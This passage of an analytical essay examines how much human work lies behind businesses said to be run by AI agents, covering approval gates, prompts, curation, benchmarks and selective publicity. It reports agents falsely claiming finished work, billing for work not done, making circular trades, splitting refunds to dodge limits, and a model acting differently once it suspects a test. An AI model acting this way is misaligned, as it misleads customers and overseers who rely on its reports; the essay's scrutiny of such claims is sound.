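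In a real shop, nobody knows for certain which requests were bad, especially among those the owner stopped. A blind recheck of a sample, like the one for corrections at Fennel Prints, works if it includes rejected requests. When requests cost little and are easy to reverse, the operator can also let a random tenth go ahead without review and see whether the results are worse than for the reviewed ones. That would be reckless for requests that could ruin the business, so evidence about the largest decisions will usually have to come from reading individual cases.

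The human act that decides an outcome may also happen outside the approval step. In *Build with Gemini XPRIZE · Submission kit*, a contest entry about his own agent-run company, Spero promises "a human hand on every send and every dollar". His best example of a caught error is a double payment of $5,807.40, which a second check of the payroll stopped. He credits the AI's own process, but he had ordered the second check, so he and the software share the credit. A log of approvals alone would not show his part.

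### How many decisions a person can make

Careful review takes time, which limits how much one person can do. Viktor Farcic, a software engineer, estimates that limit for his own one-person operation in DevOps Paradox's *Zero-Human Companies Still Need Humans* (2026). He allows about an hour for each feature his agents build, half to check whether it works and half to correct its course, so he can review about five a night. The agents could produce far more, but to review a hundred a day he would have to hire nineteen more people.

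This is one engineer's estimate, and a refund takes much less time to check than a software feature. The arithmetic applies to any gate, though:

careful decisions per day = minutes available for review ÷ minutes each decision needs.

An owner who has two hours a day to review requests, and needs six minutes for each, can make 20 careful decisions a day. If her agent sends 50 a day and she keeps spending six minutes on each, the backlog grows by 30 a day and reaches 210 after a week. Her approval then affects the business mainly by delaying it, because a supplier's offer may expire before she reads it. If she answers all 50 the same day, each gets less than two and a half minutes. She could also review 20 carefully and approve the other 30 without checking them, but then the agent would in effect decide 60% of the requests.

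An outsider can do the same calculation without seeing any requests. If an operator reports 50 approvals a day and one part-time reviewer, it is hard to believe that the reviewer checks them all carefully. For Skyfall, an outsider would need to know how many requests the three businesses send, how many people answer them and how long those people spend on them. Skyfall plans to acquire five more start-ups for Steve to run. If the same people review requests from all eight businesses, and the new ones send requests at the same rate, the reviewers' workload will be about 2.7 times what it is now.

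Better approval requests can raise a person's capacity to review them. In the experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, reviewers decided faster and approved fewer unsafe actions when the request stated an action's likely consequence as well as the evidence, though the size of the effect was very uncertain. The experiment did not test whether a confident but wrong summary could mislead the reviewer. If the agent proposing an order also writes the summary, the owner may approve a deal she would have refused had it been described accurately.

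The other remedy is to send the owner fewer requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends letting low-risk actions proceed automatically and requiring approval only for risky ones, and Skyfall's four levels work similarly. Raising the amount an AI can spend without approval can therefore increase a person's real control. An owner who lets it issue refunds of up to $100 instead of $30 may get ten requests a day instead of 50 and have time to read them. The number of approval requests would fall by 80%, which an operator could advertise as a gain in autonomy, even though the owner might be stopping more bad decisions than before.

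### Gates that nobody uses

An owner who has never refused a request could object that her approval gate still matters because it affects what the agent proposes, just as employees avoid submitting unreasonable expense claims when they know the boss reads every one. An agent whose context includes the $30 limit may offer a customer $29 to avoid waiting for approval, and one whose context includes past refusals may stop proposing similar actions. On this view, a rejection rate of zero could result from a very effective gate.

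The objection is right in some cases, but only if the agent knows about the gate. If the rule exists only in the policy engine, and the model never sees it or any record of earlier refusals, the rule cannot influence what the model proposes. Checking the prompt and the saved notes should settle whether the model has seen either. It also helps to know why nobody has used the gate. If every product in the shop costs $12 and no customer buys two, no ordinary refund will reach a $30 limit, so the owner's approval has had no effect on refunds.

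If the agent does know about the limit, many proposed refunds at $29 and $30 and very few at $31 to $40 would suggest that the limit is affecting its proposals. An agent that splits large refunds could also produce this cluster. For a cleaner test, the operator could tell the agent that the limit is $30 for a random half of customers and $60 for the rest. If the limit doesn't affect what the agent offers, refunds between $30 and $60 should be about equally common in both halves.

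Even if the test finds a strong effect, the influence comes from the person who chose the limit, perhaps months earlier, and from any past refusals that the agent remembers. An inventory should record that influence once, under instructions, and not again each time the owner clicks "accept", because the agent would have made the same offer on a day when she approved everything without reading it.

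## Tracing the human share in prompts, redesigns and chosen outputs

An intervention log for Fennel Prints starts when the agent starts running, so it omits any work the owner did beforehand. It also omits the evenings she spends rewriting the prompt between months and her choice of which finished designs to sell. The shop could therefore run for a month with no logged interventions even if most of its profit came from her work.

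### Instructions before the run

If the owner's prompt tells the agent to sell old railway posters to people furnishing a first home, charge $30, advertise on Thursdays and never give discounts, the owner has written a business plan. The agent will still make hundreds of small decisions, but the owner has already made the ones most likely to determine whether the shop earns money.

The operator can estimate how much her instructions add to profit by running the shop with her full prompt and again with a bare goal, such as "make as much profit as you can selling posters", while keeping the model, tools, budget and running time the same. The difference in average profit is the estimate. Some of that difference may come from missing facts, since an agent that hasn't been told who prints the posters will fail for reasons unrelated to business sense. She can measure this separately by adding a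 third version that has the facts but not the plan. If the shop averages $1,200 a month with the full prompt, $300 with the facts alone and a loss of $100 with the bare goal, the facts add an estimated $400 a month and the plan adds $900.

The agent's saved notes can spoil a test that compares the owner's plan with a bare goal. After months under the old prompt, the notes will be full of railway posters and $30 prices, so the agent still has the plan after the owner deletes it from the instructions. Each version needs to start with empty notes. Loyal customers whom the old plan attracted are harder to remove, and they make the bare goal look more effective than it is. Running two new shops at the same time, with separate budgets, would be a fairer comparison.

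One sentence in a prompt can greatly change a business's results, so the length of an edit is a poor measure of the human contribution. *CoffeeBench* (2026) simulates an economy of coffee businesses. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra ran two roasting companies under instructions to reach a revenue target, and in all three runs the companies made circular trades at inflated prices. When the researchers added a sentence warning of an audit, the circular trades stopped and one roaster's average revenue fell from $34,514 to $17,252.

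An instruction can also have the opposite effect from the one its author expected. In *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), a simulated seller earned an average of 33.8 under a prompt that stressed making a profit, compared with 57.5 under the standard prompt. The test covered only three buyer profiles with two attempts each, and the researchers do not treat it as evidence that such prompts generally reduce profit. When they repeated the cases where another effect had looked largest, that effect changed in size and even in direction. An operator should therefore decide which prompts to compare before seeing any results, and run each one several times.

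A long, detailed prompt does not by itself prove that the operator was responsible for a business's success, because instructions can even do harm. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) tested playbooks that an agent had written for itself. On a simulated shopping task, a small model succeeded 24.3% of the time with its whole playbook and 43.8% of the time with none. A person's instructions might do better. The paper also found that the model's own judgment of whether it had met its goal was a poor substitute for measured success, so a test of a shop should use the bank balance rather than an AI's opinion of the strategy.

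### Businesses started on a bare goal

AI agents have run several real businesses with little more than a goal as instruction. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes how Bottleneck Labs gave an agent a working iPhone app, a computer, $350 and the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now." After 24 hours the app had gone from 61 users to 66, with no new revenue, and the agent had $250.50 left. The company then gave seven models $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible, in a test described in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). The models earned nothing in 72 hours. One billed strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done, and another put itself to sleep for over 40 hours.

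Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, lets models choose their own business ideas and sell to real customers. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that three models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money. They made 12 sales, 11 of them by Claude Fable 5.2's businesses, but GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little and lost an average of $89. People still supplied some direction through the rules, which banned cold outreach, required delivery within 24 hours and excluded anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot. These restrictions ruled out many bad ideas.

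Comparing these results with those of a profitable shop that had a detailed prompt would not show that the prompt made the difference. The trials lasted only one to three days, and most human founders would also have little to show by then. The trials also had no second group of agents with the same money and tools but better instructions.

### Vending-Bench as a comparison

A simulation can easily supply that second group, because it can run the same year repeatedly. The best-known business simulation is Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which an AI agent runs a single vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day. It searches for products, emails wholesalers and sets prices, and it passes physical jobs such as restocking to a second AI agent that stands in for a human worker. Another model writes the suppliers' replies. A formula calculates sales from each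 product's normal price and sales volume, adjusting for the price charged, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

The harness, which is the same for every model, is a simple loop with tools for keeping notes. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, which was necessary because results varied between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,217.93, but in its worst run it had $476, less than it started with. One person, given only the same instructions, reached $844.05 after playing for five hours.

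The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, simulates a year and scores only the final bank balance. Some suppliers now try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The prompt contains an instruction to maximise the balance, along with the machine's location, the storage address and the fee. It also includes a suggestion to stock popular products from wholesalers, as did the prompt for Anthropic's office shop. Most of the prompt is therefore factual, but a little of it is business planning.

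These are some of the latest average balances, from Andon Labs and from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a November 15 report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

| Model | Balance after one simulated year | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 33 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times |
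| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 19 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times |

Every model gets the same prompt and tools, so differences in their operators' skill cannot explain the differences between the scores. The shared prompt's contribution can't be measured from the scores alone, but an operator could find it by replacing the prompt with her own instructions and running the simulation again. Better instructions could help a lot, since Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, nearly four times the top score. If a person wrote that strategy into the prompt and Gemini's balance rose to $40,000, about $23,500 of it would come from the person's plan.

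A model may recognise that it is in a simulation, a problem that a real shop mostly avoids. According to 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the benchmark's paper, including its rules for prices and sales, and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of a test. It placed small orders and paid about 40% more than necessary for its goods. Andon Labs attributed only part of the model's poor result to this caution.

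The wording of a replacement prompt can also suggest that the task is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while its predecessor hardly changed. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it tentative. Still, a bare goal with no names or addresses looks more like a test than an operator's usual prompt does, and a model that behaves differently for that reason would distort the comparison.

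### Changes between runs

When an operator rewrites the prompt after every failure, part of any later improvement is due to the operator. Anthropic acknowledges that the two phases of its office shop cannot be clearly separated because it kept changing the setup, so nobody can credit the newer models alone with the better finances.

A version log makes such changes visible. It has a line for every change to the model, prompt, tools, schedule, rules or saved notes, with the old and new text kept in full. For Fennel Prints, part of it might look like this:

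| Date | Change | Who made it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | New rule: look for an earlier charge before billing | Owner | Agent charged forty people double |
| June 20 | New note: thick paper adds two days to delivery | Agent | Customers complained of late parcels |
| July 1 | Newer model | Owner | Lower price |

The third column matters because an agent can also improve its own instructions. The agent wrote the note about paper. If the owner reviews its notes every Sunday and deletes the bad ones, she shares the credit for those that remain.

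Software developers already use tools that record every edit with its date and author, so keeping such a log takes little effort. An outsider can ask for it even when the operator won't publish the prompts. A list of 40 edit dates, even without the edits themselves, suggests that someone was working hard on a shop said to be run by AI.

The log records changes but not their effects. Owners tend to rewrite prompts after an unusually bad week, which is partly bad luck, so the next week will usually be better even if the new prompt does nothing. To deal with this, the operator can announce in advance a frozen period of, say, three months, during which nobody will change the model, prompt, tools or rules. People may still stock shelves and approve purchases, and the operator reports the whole period whatever happens. If a danger forces a change, the period ends there and a new one begins. The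 operator should also record the exact version of the model, because a developer can update a model without changing its name.

A frozen period has to be long enough for something new to go wrong. The June 9 rule will stop double charges in July, but it reflects what the owner learned in June. The agent shows its own ability in how it handles a problem that nobody has written a rule for, such as a printer that goes out of business in August.

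If the operator keeps the old versions, she can also divide up the credit for past improvements. Suppose Fennel Prints goes from losing $400 a month in January to earning $900 in June, after a new model and several new prompts. The owner runs all four combinations in a simulation that reproduces both results:

| | January prompt | June prompt |
|---|---|---|
| January model | −$400 | $500 |
| June model | $100 | $900 |

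The total gain is $1,300. Changing the prompt adds $900 with the old model and $800 with the new one, so the owner's rewriting accounts for roughly two-thirds of the improvement. The prompt adds less with the new model because that model already avoids some of the mistakes the June prompt was meant to prevent. If the prompt's effect had depended more on the model, the two figures would be further apart and any single percentage would be misleading.

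### What set HurumoAI's agents working

People also affect a business between runs by deciding when to start the next one. In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a start-up in which every executive and employee except him was an AI agent. He described it in his podcast *Shell Game* and in Wired. The agents had names, job titles, email, Slack accounts and telephone voices, and they kept notes on what they had done.

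Ratliff found that the agents did almost nothing unless something triggered them. They would report progress on user testing or marketing that had never taken place. Once triggered, they were hard to stop. After he joked on Slack that some talk of hiking sounded like a company offsite, the agents began to plan one and exchanged more than 150 messages while he was away. His attempts to stop them prompted more replies, and they continued until they had used up the $30 of credit he had bought to run them.

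Things improved when Matty Bohacek, a Stanford student, wrote software that let Ratliff call a meeting, choose its topic and participants, and limit how many times each could speak. After about three months, the company had a working prototype of Sloth Surf, a web service that procrastinates on the user's behalf. The agents did much of the talking and coding, but Ratliff decided when they met, and Bohacek built the speaking limit that made them finish.

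A count of interventions would give Ratliff's joke, which used up the whole budget, the same weight as a correction to one email. A better record would trace each piece of work to what started it, such as a message from the operator, a customer's order, a fixed schedule or another agent. If 80% of a company's useful work starts with messages from its founder, the company depends on the founder even if each message is one line long. A schedule counts as a human instruction given in advance, unless the agent set it.

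### Choosing among outputs

Truth Terminal, an AI account on the social network X, became famous in 2024. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, had trained its language model partly on long conversations between AI models. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. It later promoted GOAT, a cryptocurrency created by a stranger, which reached a market value of hundreds of millions of dollars. Press reports called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire. The model wrote the posts, but Ayrey reviewed them before they went out.

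Curation is human choice among an agent's outputs, prompts or runs before the public sees the result. Information theory gives one way to measure it. Choosing one of *N* drafts supplies at most log₂ *N* bits of information, so picking one of 16 supplies at most 4 bits, as much as the answers to four yes-or-no questions. The figure is lower if the choice is predictable, for instance if the reviewer nearly always takes the first draft. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries roughly one bit per letter. At that rate, a 250-character post contains about 250 bits, and a reviewer who picked it from 16 drafts contributed less than 2% of them.

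The effect on quality is much larger. If the quality of drafts follows a normal distribution, the best of 16 is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, which makes it better than about 96% of all drafts. The gain rises quickly at first and then slows down:

| Drafts per published item | Most information the choice can supply | Average advantage of the best draft |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.56 standard deviations |
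| 16 | 4 bits | 1.77 |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 3.24 |

Suppose the designs at Fennel Prints sell 20 copies on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If the owner does none of the drawing but always picks the best of 16 designs, the ones she picks sell about 38 copies each, nearly double the average.

That assumes she can tell which design will sell. If her ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with actual sales, the advantage halves and she sells about 29. If she picks by rolling a sixteen-sided die, she still supplies 4 bits, but the advantage disappears. The number of bits therefore measures only how much she narrowed the options. The gain in quality depends on her taste and on how much the drafts differ, because when they are nearly identical, even the best one is close to the average.

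Neither figure establishes who the author is. The first supports Ayrey's account, since a reviewer who only picks among drafts cannot have supplied most of the words. The second means that a reader who judges a model by its published posts may be judging only its top few percent. A choice can also matter far more than its size in bits suggests. For example, the choice of whether to promote a cryptocurrency is only one bit. Choices also add up when published posts go back into the model's notes or training, because each choice then influences later drafts.

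An operator can measure how much a person's choice of drafts improves results by publishing a randomly picked draft every fifth time, without marking it, and comparing how the random and chosen drafts do. If the operator hasn't done this, it helps to ask how many drafts were produced for each published item. Running sixteen ventures and publicising one is the same kind of selection.

AI Village, by contrast, publishes its transcripts online. In this project, which the nonprofit Sage started in April 2025, several AI agents each have a computer and share a group chat. Their first goal was to raise money for a charity of their choice, and they raised about $2,000. The organisers chose the goal, the models and the working hours, and in the early weeks visitors could also write to the agents in the chat. If a summary credits the agents with an idea, a reader can search the transcripts to see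 whether a visitor proposed it first. But the organisers write the summaries, and few people will read thousands of messages to check one, so the transcripts are mostly useful to someone who already has a particular claim in mind.

### Who was posting on Moltbook

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) describes Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. People could read it but were not supposed to post. Screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness soon spread around the world, and many readers took the conversations for spontaneous machine behaviour.

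The security company Wiz found the site's database exposed and counted about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 per person. That average is a poor guide to the typical owner, because nothing limited how many accounts one person could open. Wiz researcher Gal Nagli said his own agent had registered 500,000 accounts. The site also had no reliable way to check that an "agent" was an AI.

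*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to use timing to separate agents acting alone from those prompted by people. Many of the agents wake at fixed intervals, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while one that a person prompts at odd moments should post less regularly. The paper measures this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. An account that posts exactly every four hours has a value of zero. By this test, the accounts that started the story of awakening machines showed clear signs of human involvement.

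A security breach on January 31 made it possible to check the classification. The breach took the site offline and cancelled the agents' login credentials, and the regular accounts could return only after their operators noticed and logged them back in. The difference between the two groups supports the classification, but even the most independent agents on the site needed a person to get them back online.

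Regular timing is weak evidence of independence, because a person can schedule posts and an agent that responds to events will post irregularly without human help. High volume is slightly better evidence. The busiest account in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes, a pace no person could keep up for long by typing. But the researchers did not verify that the accounts were non-human, and a simple script can post that fast without any AI.

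Even a genuine agent on Moltbook had a character written by a person. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that the agents follow text files in which their creators set out beliefs, personality and rules for posting. Some creators may leave the agent a lot of freedom and others very little. An agent whose file tells it to wonder about its consciousness can post about it every four hours for a month without human intervention, and its record would show perfect autonomy even though a person chose the topic. Replacing that file with a blank one would be equivalent to the bare-goal test for a shop.

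### Human founders get advice too

A defender of AI-run businesses could object that this holds agents to a standard no person meets. Founders learn from investors, mentors and books. A franchise restaurant owner gets a manual that sets the menu, the suppliers and even the napkin colour, yet we still say she runs the restaurant.

An agent that follows instructions still plays a part in running a business. If Luna follows a good plan well at Andon Market, she deserves to be called a manager as much as a franchise owner who follows the company's manual does. But nobody credits the franchise owner with inventing the menu, and investors who want to know whether the owner could succeed without the manual would look at what she did before buying the franchise. A founder can also ignore much of a mentor's advice, whereas an agent usually has to obey its operator's prompt.

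An AI working from a prompt and a franchise owner working from a manual can fairly be judged by the same test, which is how much the result would change with a different model or owner. If a much weaker model earns nearly as much with the operator's prompt, most of the credit belongs to the prompt, just as a franchise that prospers under any owner owes its success to the manual. On Vending-Bench, by contrast, results varied widely between models. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists Grok 4.3 with an average of $35 at the end of the year, while Gemini 4 Carbon finished the same benchmark with $16,484.

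## Correcting for publicity and selective reporting

An owner who publishes the best of sixteen drafts makes one agent look better than it is. Founders, investors and reporters do the same for AI-run businesses as a group by choosing which ventures to publicize. They seldom need to lie to distort the evidence, because a shop that runs itself makes a better story than one whose owner answers the difficult emails every evening.

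### Who gains from a story of autonomy

Founders who are raising money probably gain the most from claims that AI runs a business. Polsia, a platform whose AI agents build and run companies for its users, advertised "500+ companies and $450k+ ARR, all on autopilot" in its launch listing, Product Hunt's *Polsia*. (ARR is annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of subscriptions.) The listing also advertised that the AI was negotiating with investors for its own funding round. According to the podcast GTMnow, the founder raised $30 million at a valuation of $250 million with himself as the only employee. In True Ventures' *Polsia*, one of his investors presents the company as a sign that the one-person company is "no longer a metaphor". Investors also have a stake in the story once they have put money in, so their agreement with the founder should not count as independent evidence.

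People who sell agent tools have a similar interest. In *How Our AI Agent Generated €76K in Revenue in 49 Days*, Alexandrov credits the revenue to an agent named Mike, which runs on a €549 device that Alexandrov built and sells. If all the revenue came from the device, that is about 138 sales. Mike promotes the device in comments on Reddit and YouTube, but nobody can tell how much of the revenue Mike earned without knowing how many devices would have sold anyway.

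AI labs earn more when customers trust agents with long unsupervised jobs, though they also want a reputation for candour about risks. Andon Labs has both interests, since it studies AI safety and owns Pion, a platform for autonomous companies. Faisal reports that it ran Make Me a Million-Bench on Pion.

Safety researchers who want to warn the public need its attention. A headline about an AI that fired a worker attracts more attention than one about an AI that recommended a dismissal after its owners asked a leading question. The warning may be right either way, but the first headline makes agents look more independent than they are.

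Journalists need readers, and often need access to the people they cover. In *How a Solo Founder Cloned Himself With AI*, henrythe9th describes asking Polsia's founder for an interview and getting his AI instead, and writes that this "might have been better than interviewing a human". But software that a company built and instructed is a poor source on how much human help the company needs.

A person's motive for making a claim suggests which facts are likely to be missing, though it doesn't make the claim false. Founders may leave out the people who helped, toolmakers may leave out the sales that would have happened without their tool, and people warning about an agent's behavior may leave out the prompt that triggered it.

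### The ventures nobody hears about

Suppose people start 1,000 AI-run businesses and 20 succeed. Reporters cover all 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures. Readers then hear about 69 ventures, and the success rate they see is

20 ÷ (20 + 49) = 29%.

The true rate is 2%. Every one of the 69 stories could be accurate.

The distortion depends on how much likelier a success is to get publicity than a failure. Here it is 20 times likelier, since reporters covered 100% of successes and 5% of failures. The correction is easiest with odds. The published odds are 20 successes to 49 failures, and dividing them by 20 gives 1 to 49, which is the true rate of 2%. A reader who doesn't know the ratio can still try several:

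| How much likelier a success is to get publicity | True success rate when readers see 29% |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 29% |
| 5 times | 8% |
| 20 times | 2% |
| 50 times | 0.8% |

The same selection also hides human input, because help makes success more likely. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 ventures get a lot of human help and 16 of them succeed, while only four of the other 800 do. These heavily assisted ventures are then 20% of the total but 80% of the successes. Someone who studies only famous successes will mostly see heavily assisted ventures, and if the founders don't disclose the help, the successes will look like the best evidence that agents can manage alone.

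The best remedy for selective reporting is to find a group of ventures whose organiser reported every result. Andon Labs did this for Make Me a Million-Bench by listing all 15 businesses with their sales and losses. The losses ranged from $18 to $503 and totalled about $2,740. One business, Santa Picked Up, made four sales in just over three days, and a less scrupulous operator could have announced only that one. Andon Labs had some reason to be selective because it owns a platform for such companies.

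Platforms that start many companies make selective reporting very easy. Todasco, who tried Polsia, compares its output in *The Startup Slop Problem* to an old swindle called the Baltimore Stockbroker. The broker tells half his list that a share will rise and the other half that it will fall, then writes again only to those who got the correct prediction. If he starts with 1,024 people, one will get ten correct predictions in a row. The comparison is about the numbers more than the intent. If a platform has started 118,000 companies and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing well, about 12 will do well, which is enough to fill a page of testimonials.

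### Polsia and its critics

Polsia drew unusually detailed scrutiny in 2026. An anonymous and openly hostile website, *$30M for AISLOP*, published figures taken from the company's public data on May 22. ("Polsia" is "AI slop" spelled backwards.) Polsia was advertising more than 120,000 companies. Its data included 118,683, of which 7,437 (6.3%) were active. None of the 16 companies in a showcase on the platform had any revenue.

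The website also challenged Polsia's claim to be approaching $10 million in annual recurring revenue. The actual figure, $9.7 million, was 30 days of receipts multiplied by 12. Subscriptions made up about $4.6 million of it, another $1.9 million was money customers had paid in for advertising, and most of the rest came from one-off purchases. The founder, Ben Broca, who also appears in interviews as Ben Cera, acknowledged to The Next New Thing that some of the revenue was not recurring. He said that "run rate" was a common way to describe a fast-growing business, and that about 50% of customers left in their first month, many of them having signed up only to look around. On Mixergy's *Polsia*, an interview about the same criticisms, he used the term "run rate" for the $10 million.

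The critics also overstated their case. They argue that truly recurring revenue "rounds to $0" because, if 48% of customers leave each month, only 0.04% remain after a year. That assumes old customers leave as fast as new ones. If half leave in the first month and a tenth of the remainder leave in each later month, about 16% remain after a year, roughly 400 times as many. Most of Polsia's customers in May were new, so the 48% probably reflects newcomers far more than settled users.

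The critics' evidence of human input has a similar weakness. They found software that human reviewers use to grade the AI's runs, and concluded that Polsia was "not autonomous". But reviewers who grade runs afterwards may have no effect on the companies involved, much as Amazon's labellers improved its checkout system without handling the day's sales. To show that the reviewers do have an effect, the critics would need evidence that a grade changed what an agent did for a particular customer. The administrators' power to override any company is also weak evidence, because they may never have used it.

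Broca himself gives a better reason for doubt. Fortune reports that he does work with people, and that he calls an outsourced "virtual team" his solution to working alone. A company can therefore truthfully say it has no employees and still depend on human work. None of these accounts gives the team's hours or tasks, so it is unclear how much his company depends on the team's work.

### A $1.8 billion company with two employees

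Medvi, a telehealth company that sells weight-loss drugs, became the best-known example of a tiny AI company after a New York Times profile in early April 2026. Its founder, Matthew Gallagher, started it with $20,000 and later brought in his brother. A sceptical article on the healthcare technology site Telecare Aware repeats the figures the company gave the newspaper: $401 million in revenue in 2025, 250,000 customers and a profit of $65 million. The $1.8 billion in the headline was the company's sales forecast for 2026. Many readers thought Medvi had fulfilled a prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, of a one-person company worth $1 billion, but a sales forecast doesn't measure a company's value.

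"Two employees" is also a poor measure of human input. According to Mediaweek's *AI could make MEDVi $1b in sales*, outsourced partners did the rest of the work. Someone has to assess patients, prescribe the drugs, prepare them and send them out. If each of the 250,000 customers took up only ten minutes of a clinician's time in a year, that would be almost 42,000 hours, or about 21 full-time jobs. Medvi's headcount would still be two, because those people would be on another company's payroll. It was also unclear whether Medvi was run by AI or by a founder who made the decisions and used AI tools for much of the work.

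The New York Times profile of MEDVi drew scrutiny within days. Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, pointed out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had warned the company before the profile appeared. Moneywise listed several things the profile had left out, including the FDA's letter, a class action lawsuit, and allegations of deepfake images and misleading advertisements. In *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup*, the research firm Forrester told its readers to keep a "healthy skepticism".

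The allegations about fake photographs affect how to interpret the sales, though not the count of people who did the work. If misleading advertisements brought in a large share of the customers, the revenue is weak evidence that AI made two people extraordinarily productive.

### Launches, later months and novelty

Reporters tend to cover an AI-run business when it opens or makes an announcement, and few return once it is trading normally. Skyfall AI received coverage when it had practised on a theme-park game but had not yet bought anything. In July 2026, Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* described its plan to buy a small business and double the revenue in six months, and judged that no earlier experiment had "gone as far as Skyfall".

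The first results came in November, when Skyfall AI launched its agent harness, Steve-001. Skyfall said in its press release that one business had multiplied its monthly revenue by 2.3 over the last quarter. The second had "stabilized" after five years of decline and was winning new customers, and the third had been on the system for only a week. Stanciuc, drawing on results that Skyfall had shared before the launch, reported in The Next Web that the second business's revenue was still 3% below its level when Skyfall bought it.

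Both descriptions of the second business may be correct, depending on how its revenue changed from month to month. If revenue fell 5% at first and has since recovered a little, "stabilized" is fair. If it fell steadily by 3% over two months, it was shrinking at about 17% a year, which could be the old decline continuing. Monthly figures would show which happened, and Skyfall must have them. Skyfall deserves some credit for giving a reporter the less flattering figure, though it left that figure out of its own release.

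Some of the first business's growth may also have come before the agents took over, because the figure covers a quarter and Skyfall had run the business on Steve for "over two months". The release gives no dollar amounts, and a rise in monthly revenue from $1,000 to $2,300 is a much smaller achievement than one from $100,000 to $230,000. Skyfall also had more than one chance to succeed. If any small business under new owners has a 20% chance of doubling its revenue, the chance that at least one of three will do so is 49%. The reported growth may still be accurate, but a claim about Steve should be based on all the businesses, followed for the same number of months.

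The simplest correction for launch coverage is to look up every venture again at fixed intervals, say six and twelve months after the first story, and to record its status even if there has been no further news. A dead website counts as a result, as does a business that still trades but no longer mentions its agent.

Novelty also distorts results from the early months, because some customers come for the AI rather than the goods. A post in Luna's name on Andon Market's website acknowledges this and adds that such curiosity won't sustain a three-year lease. An operator can estimate the effect by counting customers who return or by asking new ones how they heard of the shop. A venture can avoid the problem by hiding its agent from customers, which is one advantage of Skyfall's decision to keep its businesses anonymous.

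### When the story is the product

Many small AI-run ventures sell advice on how to start an AI-run venture. Operation Talon published more than 20 digital products in nine days. It made its first sale, a $29 playbook, on day eight, and based on that sale announced that "playbooks outsell everything". In *Day 10*, an agent named Jarvis reported no revenue while offering a 58,000-word blueprint about its own business for $97.

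If one of these guides sells well, that shows demand for stories about AI-run businesses, but it doesn't show that the guide's method works for anything else. A checker should therefore separate revenue that depends on the story (guides, courses, sponsorship, visits from curious people) from revenue the business would still earn if customers didn't know about the agent.

Running Unattended is a useful case because it sold its own story but also openly reported its poor sales. Its owner gave an agent named Tally $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000. Tally first offered a $39 playbook containing the system it ran on, including its instructions, note-keeping method and kill switch. It would have had to sell 257 copies to reach the target. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* shows no sales on the second day. According to that day's log, Tally had also found another AI that sold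 similar kits and still had no revenue after about 200 days.

Running Unattended's *Week 2* (2026), dated October 12, reports that by day 15 Tally had switched to making visual effects for a game engine, a product unrelated to its own story. Revenue was still zero. The site had 61 visitors in the second week, and two strangers opened a $6 checkout but left without paying. Tally considered its $10,000 target out of reach and expected to earn between nothing and $500 in the remaining 45 days. That period ended on November 26, and the venture's outcome remains unclear. Anyone citing the original target or the early lack of revenue should first look for the final figure.

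In the same report, all 28 scheduled work sessions took place without the owner, who had not replied to a message since the second day, although he had carried out one request. The median session lasted about four minutes instead of the planned 60, usually because Tally had decided that the rest of the work had to wait for him. One shop also blocked Tally's browser when it tried to sign up to list the effects, so a person had to open the account. The owner's absence therefore limited the business, even though a promoter could cite the 28 unattended sessions as evidence of almost complete autonomy.

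### Giving credit for candour

Tally's reports are better evidence than most founders' accounts. The target and the deadline were public from the start, so nobody could replace them with easier ones unnoticed. The week-two report set a test for October 16, under which fewer than 50 views of the new product page would mean that the sales channels had failed. It also listed unanswered requests to the owner and two false statements that the site had published. Rogue Agents' *Building in public with AI agents* (2026), an account in the name of another AI, similarly reports that the project had no sign-ups and no revenue, and that it had to remove fake statistics from its site.

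Frank reporting can also be marketing. Running Unattended used the honesty of its log to help sell the playbook. A frank report is also still the operator's or the agent's own word, and an agent can be sincere and wrong. Readers see Tally's copy of the sales figures, not a statement from the payment company. Still, a venture that commits to publishing its results on a schedule, including the zeros, before it knows how things will turn out deserves more trust than one whose first report is of a great success. It has given up the easiest way to mislead people, which is to wait for a good month and publish that.

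### Comic failures and claims of human control

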